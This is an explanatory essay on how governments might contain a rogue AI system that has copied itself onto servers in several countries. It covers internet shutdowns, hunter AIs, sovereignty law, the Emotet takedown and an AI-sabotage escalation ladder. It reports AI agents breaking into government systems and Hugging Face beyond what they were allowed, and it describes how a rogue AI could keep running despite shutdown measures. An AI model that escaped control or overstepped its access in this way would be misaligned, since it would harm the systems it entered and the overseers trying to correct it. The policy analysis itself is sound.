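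Shutting down the domain name system would leave the engineers trying to stop a rogue AI unable to open their email, but it might not stop the AI. Domain names are a convenience for people, and a capable AI could store the numerical IP addresses it needs and keep operating.

The third way is to disconnect the equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks to one another, and undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But companies also have private cables, and satellites and connections within countries would still work. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government.

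Any of these would do enormous damage if it worked, because banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces all depend on the internet. A shutdown in the United States would also raise the legal doubts about section 706 of the Communications Act, and the president has no authority over a network company in Tokyo.

Vermeer judged that the attacks on routing and domain names might be feasible, at least for a while, but that physical disconnection probably wouldn't be unless much of the internet were rebuilt in advance. None of these measures would remove the AI from machines it was already on. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

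### Sending AI against AI

The remaining option is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue system. Vermeer described two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for machines running the rogue system and delete it.

Both would need to break into other people's computers. The vermin would also need to modify themselves to run on different machines, and would ideally include an off switch for use afterwards, though the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer suggested that officials might omit the switch if stopping the rogue AI mattered more than cleaning up later, but that would leave a second program running that nobody could stop.

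An AI built to hunt the rogue system would need enough freedom to beat an opponent that follows no rules while staying under human control, and it may be impossible to build one that does both. Its one real advantage would be that the government could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to gather computing power from stolen machines.

Vermeer considered these tools more likely to work and less destructive than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative. Part of the technology may already be in development. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme to build agents that move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets. The documents concern military adversaries, and nothing in them suggests that the Army plans to use the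 agents on a rogue AI. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that such a system would be "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already knowingly attacked targets that nobody meant them to attack.

Krueger's objection applies even more strongly to a hunter that copies itself. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would presumably have specific targets, while a hunter might have to search millions of private computers, including those of hospitals and foreign governments. If it mistook an ordinary AI service for the rogue system, it could do much of the damage it was meant to prevent.

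Vermeer suggested first using AI tools to hunt the rogue system, then shutting down the internet to contain what was left, and using the nuclear pulse only if everything else had failed. The AI tools come first because they need the internet to reach their targets. Even this combination might fail, so he put more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis.

### The law on entering a foreign server

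Dealing with the eight copies in the uncooperative country would require a much smaller operation than a global shutdown. Cyber Command might be able to delete them remotely, as it disrupted Trickbot in 2020. US law would determine who could approve the operation, and international law would determine whether it violated the host country's rights.

Every state has authority over its own territory, including the computers in it. Governments disagree about whether another state breaks the law merely by entering one of those computers without permission.

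| View of sovereignty | Who has taken it | What it would mean for deleting the eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle, with no separate rule against entering a computer | Britain, in 2018 | Lawful, unless the operation coerces the host government or amounts to force |
| A rule that an operation breaks only if its effects are serious enough | Germany, in 2021 | Probably lawful if the servers keep working for everyone else |
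| A rule that unauthorised entry can break by itself | France, in 2019, and the African Union, in 2024 | Unlawful, unless the United States has a recognised excuse |

The American position is close to Britain's. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that a remote operation on a computer in another country is not automatically unlawful, though it can be in some circumstances. Ney, the former Pentagon general counsel, likewise found too little consistent practice among states to establish a general ban. On this view, the United States could lawfully delete the eight copies without the host's consent if it affected nothing else. The host might disagree, and a court is unlikely to settle the dispute in time to affect the operation.

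Many governments also hold that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The duty fits the case of a rogue AI system well because a host state can breach it without directing the harm, if it knew about the harm and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Washington could make sure the host government knew by sending it the addresses of the eight machines.

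If the host still did nothing, it would be in breach, and the United States could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use, within limits, to make another state meet its obligations. But the United States told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to show that this duty is a binding general rule, so it would have trouble accusing the host of breaking it. Countermeasures require some breach by the host, because an AI system that acts for nobody has no international obligations to break.

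Necessity is a better fit because it does not depend on who caused the danger. Officials could rely on it before they knew who was responsible, or when nobody was to blame. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state may plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state.

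The conditions are strict, though. Clean drinking water is plainly an essential interest, but the danger may no longer be imminent because the utility's engineers have already switched to manual control. The operation must also be the only way to protect the water, and it would not be if a phone call to the hosting company would work. Finally, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. This would probably not rule out the plea if the model had escaped from a private American laboratory, but it almost certainly would if the model were an Army AI agent.

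The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Governments generally judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so one that kills people or destroys buildings can count as force. Deleting eight copies of a model without physical damage almost certainly would not count as force, but bombing the data centre would, as would most versions of Vermeer's nuclear option.

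If the poisoned water killed many people, the attack could be serious enough to count as an armed attack had a state carried it out. Most governments count only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. It also claims a right to act against a non-state actor in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop that actor, which it relied on in Syria in 2014. Many states reject that claim, and no government appears to have publicly extended it from armed groups to software that nobody directs.

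The United States therefore has a reasonable case for a narrow deletion but a poor one for any operation that breaks equipment. Even a narrow deletion might lead the host government to refuse to help with the next copy.

### Consent and the Emotet takedown

Consent removes most of these problems. If the Dutch authorities agree to an operation on a Dutch server, the operation does not violate Dutch sovereignty, whichever view of sovereignty is right. Better still, Dutch police can carry out the operation themselves under Dutch law.

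The January 2021 operation against the Emotet botnet is an example of countries acting together against malicious software that had spread across borders. Emotet spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the hijacked computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. The Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, of which over 45,000 appeared to be in the United States.

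The Emotet botnet ran on several hundred servers around the world. Police in different countries took control of the servers at about the same time, so the operators could not simply move to the ones that remained. Foreign police then replaced Emotet's file on the servers with their own. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update and lost contact with the operators. In April 2021 the file removed Emotet from those computers.

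German investigators began working on the Emotet case in August 2018, about two and a half years before the takedown. Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, with the help of computers infected with Trickbot. Even so, the operation achieved more than any of the countries could have alone, and the governments involved did not argue afterwards about sovereignty.

Sixty copies of an AI system on expensive chips would be easier to deal with in one way, because they are far fewer than the 1.6 million home and office computers infected with Emotet malware. But those computers depended on central servers, which police could use to reach all of them. Each AI copy could keep working alone, so police would have to find all 60, and if they missed one, they might have to start again.

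US agencies would have to act against the copies within hours or days. About 80 countries, not including China or Russia, belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point available day and night. If a copy were running in the Netherlands, the FBI could use the Dutch contact point to ask police there to make the hosting company preserve its records. However, the convention was written to collect evidence for criminal cases and does not give anyone the power to order a foreign model shut down.

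Governments could close some of that gap before an emergency by agreeing on what evidence would justify an urgent request, which official would receive it and how quickly a provider should isolate the machine. They could also consent in advance to narrow operations by one another's police. Vermeer similarly found that planned local and national action with partners would probably do more than anything drastic the United States did alone. Such an agreement would not by itself reach the eight copies unless the uncooperative government also decided that a rogue AI on its territory put it in danger.

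### When the dangerous system is in America

The United States hosts more large data centres than any other country, and American companies built most of the leading models. Other governments may therefore need American help more often than the US government needs theirs.

Australia has had a mild version of this problem. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal Australian government server. Australia opened a forensic investigation. No public account suggests that Australia tried to enter OpenAI's computers, and it had little reason to, since OpenAI had disclosed the access and could stop its own agents. The US is also at risk. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reports unsuccessful attempts to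 hack official websites in the US and Canada.

If a model in Virginia were disabling hospitals in France and its American provider did not respond, the French government could call the Justice Department. The FBI could then seek a warrant or get the provider to act. If that took too long, France's cyber forces might delete the model themselves. France would have to justify this on grounds of necessity, because it takes a strict view of sovereignty. The United States has claimed a similar freedom for its own forces, so it could hardly call the intrusion automatically unlawful.

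American officials would probably object if a foreign government, even an allied one, hacked into a US data centre to stop a copy of the system. They might not know at first whether the intruders were French or Russian, and the operation could damage other customers' machines. The foreign officials involved could also face prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption covers only American agencies, and the Justice Department has charged Chinese and Russian officers with hacking American targets.

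Emotet again shows how much a country's reaction to foreign interference with its computers depends on consent. Foreign police put a file on Emotet's servers that changed software on American computers, and the Justice Department publicly welcomed it. The FBI had been part of the operation from the start and knew what the file would do. A foreign government that did the same without warning, even to stop a real danger, might look like an attacker.

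### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists think foreign action against American AI should be expected and could even make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers will act to stop a rival from building an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else. They have reason to sabotage the project because the rival could use the AI to crush its competitors, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

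They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are hard to protect, since a state would need years and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars to bury a large data centre, and spies and hackers could still get in. A government that knows its rivals can ruin a reckless project should be less willing to start one. The threatened actions form a ladder:

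1. spying on the developer's staff and offices;
2. secret sabotage, such as damaging a model during training;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

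The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell when an AI project has become dangerous enough to trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event that satellites can detect, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, inside a building that also runs harmless work, and even its developer may not know when that has happened. A rival that acts too early attacks a commercial data centre for no good reason, while one that waits for certainty may act too late. In either case, the country under attack may retaliate, even if the attack is proportionate by the ladder's standards.

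Inspections would help with this, but they would require rivals to show each other their most valuable technology. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it had complete access to its own computers. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less. The threat of sabotage also works best at deterring a deliberate race for power. OpenAI did not choose to lose control of its agents, so a threat could have influenced only how carefully it ran its tests.

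Sabotage would be of little use once a model had spread. An attack on one project might stop it before the weights leave the laboratory. But if 60 copies were running in four countries, destroying a data centre in Virginia would remove some and leave the rest running. It might also incapacitate the engineers who knew most about how to find the remaining copies.
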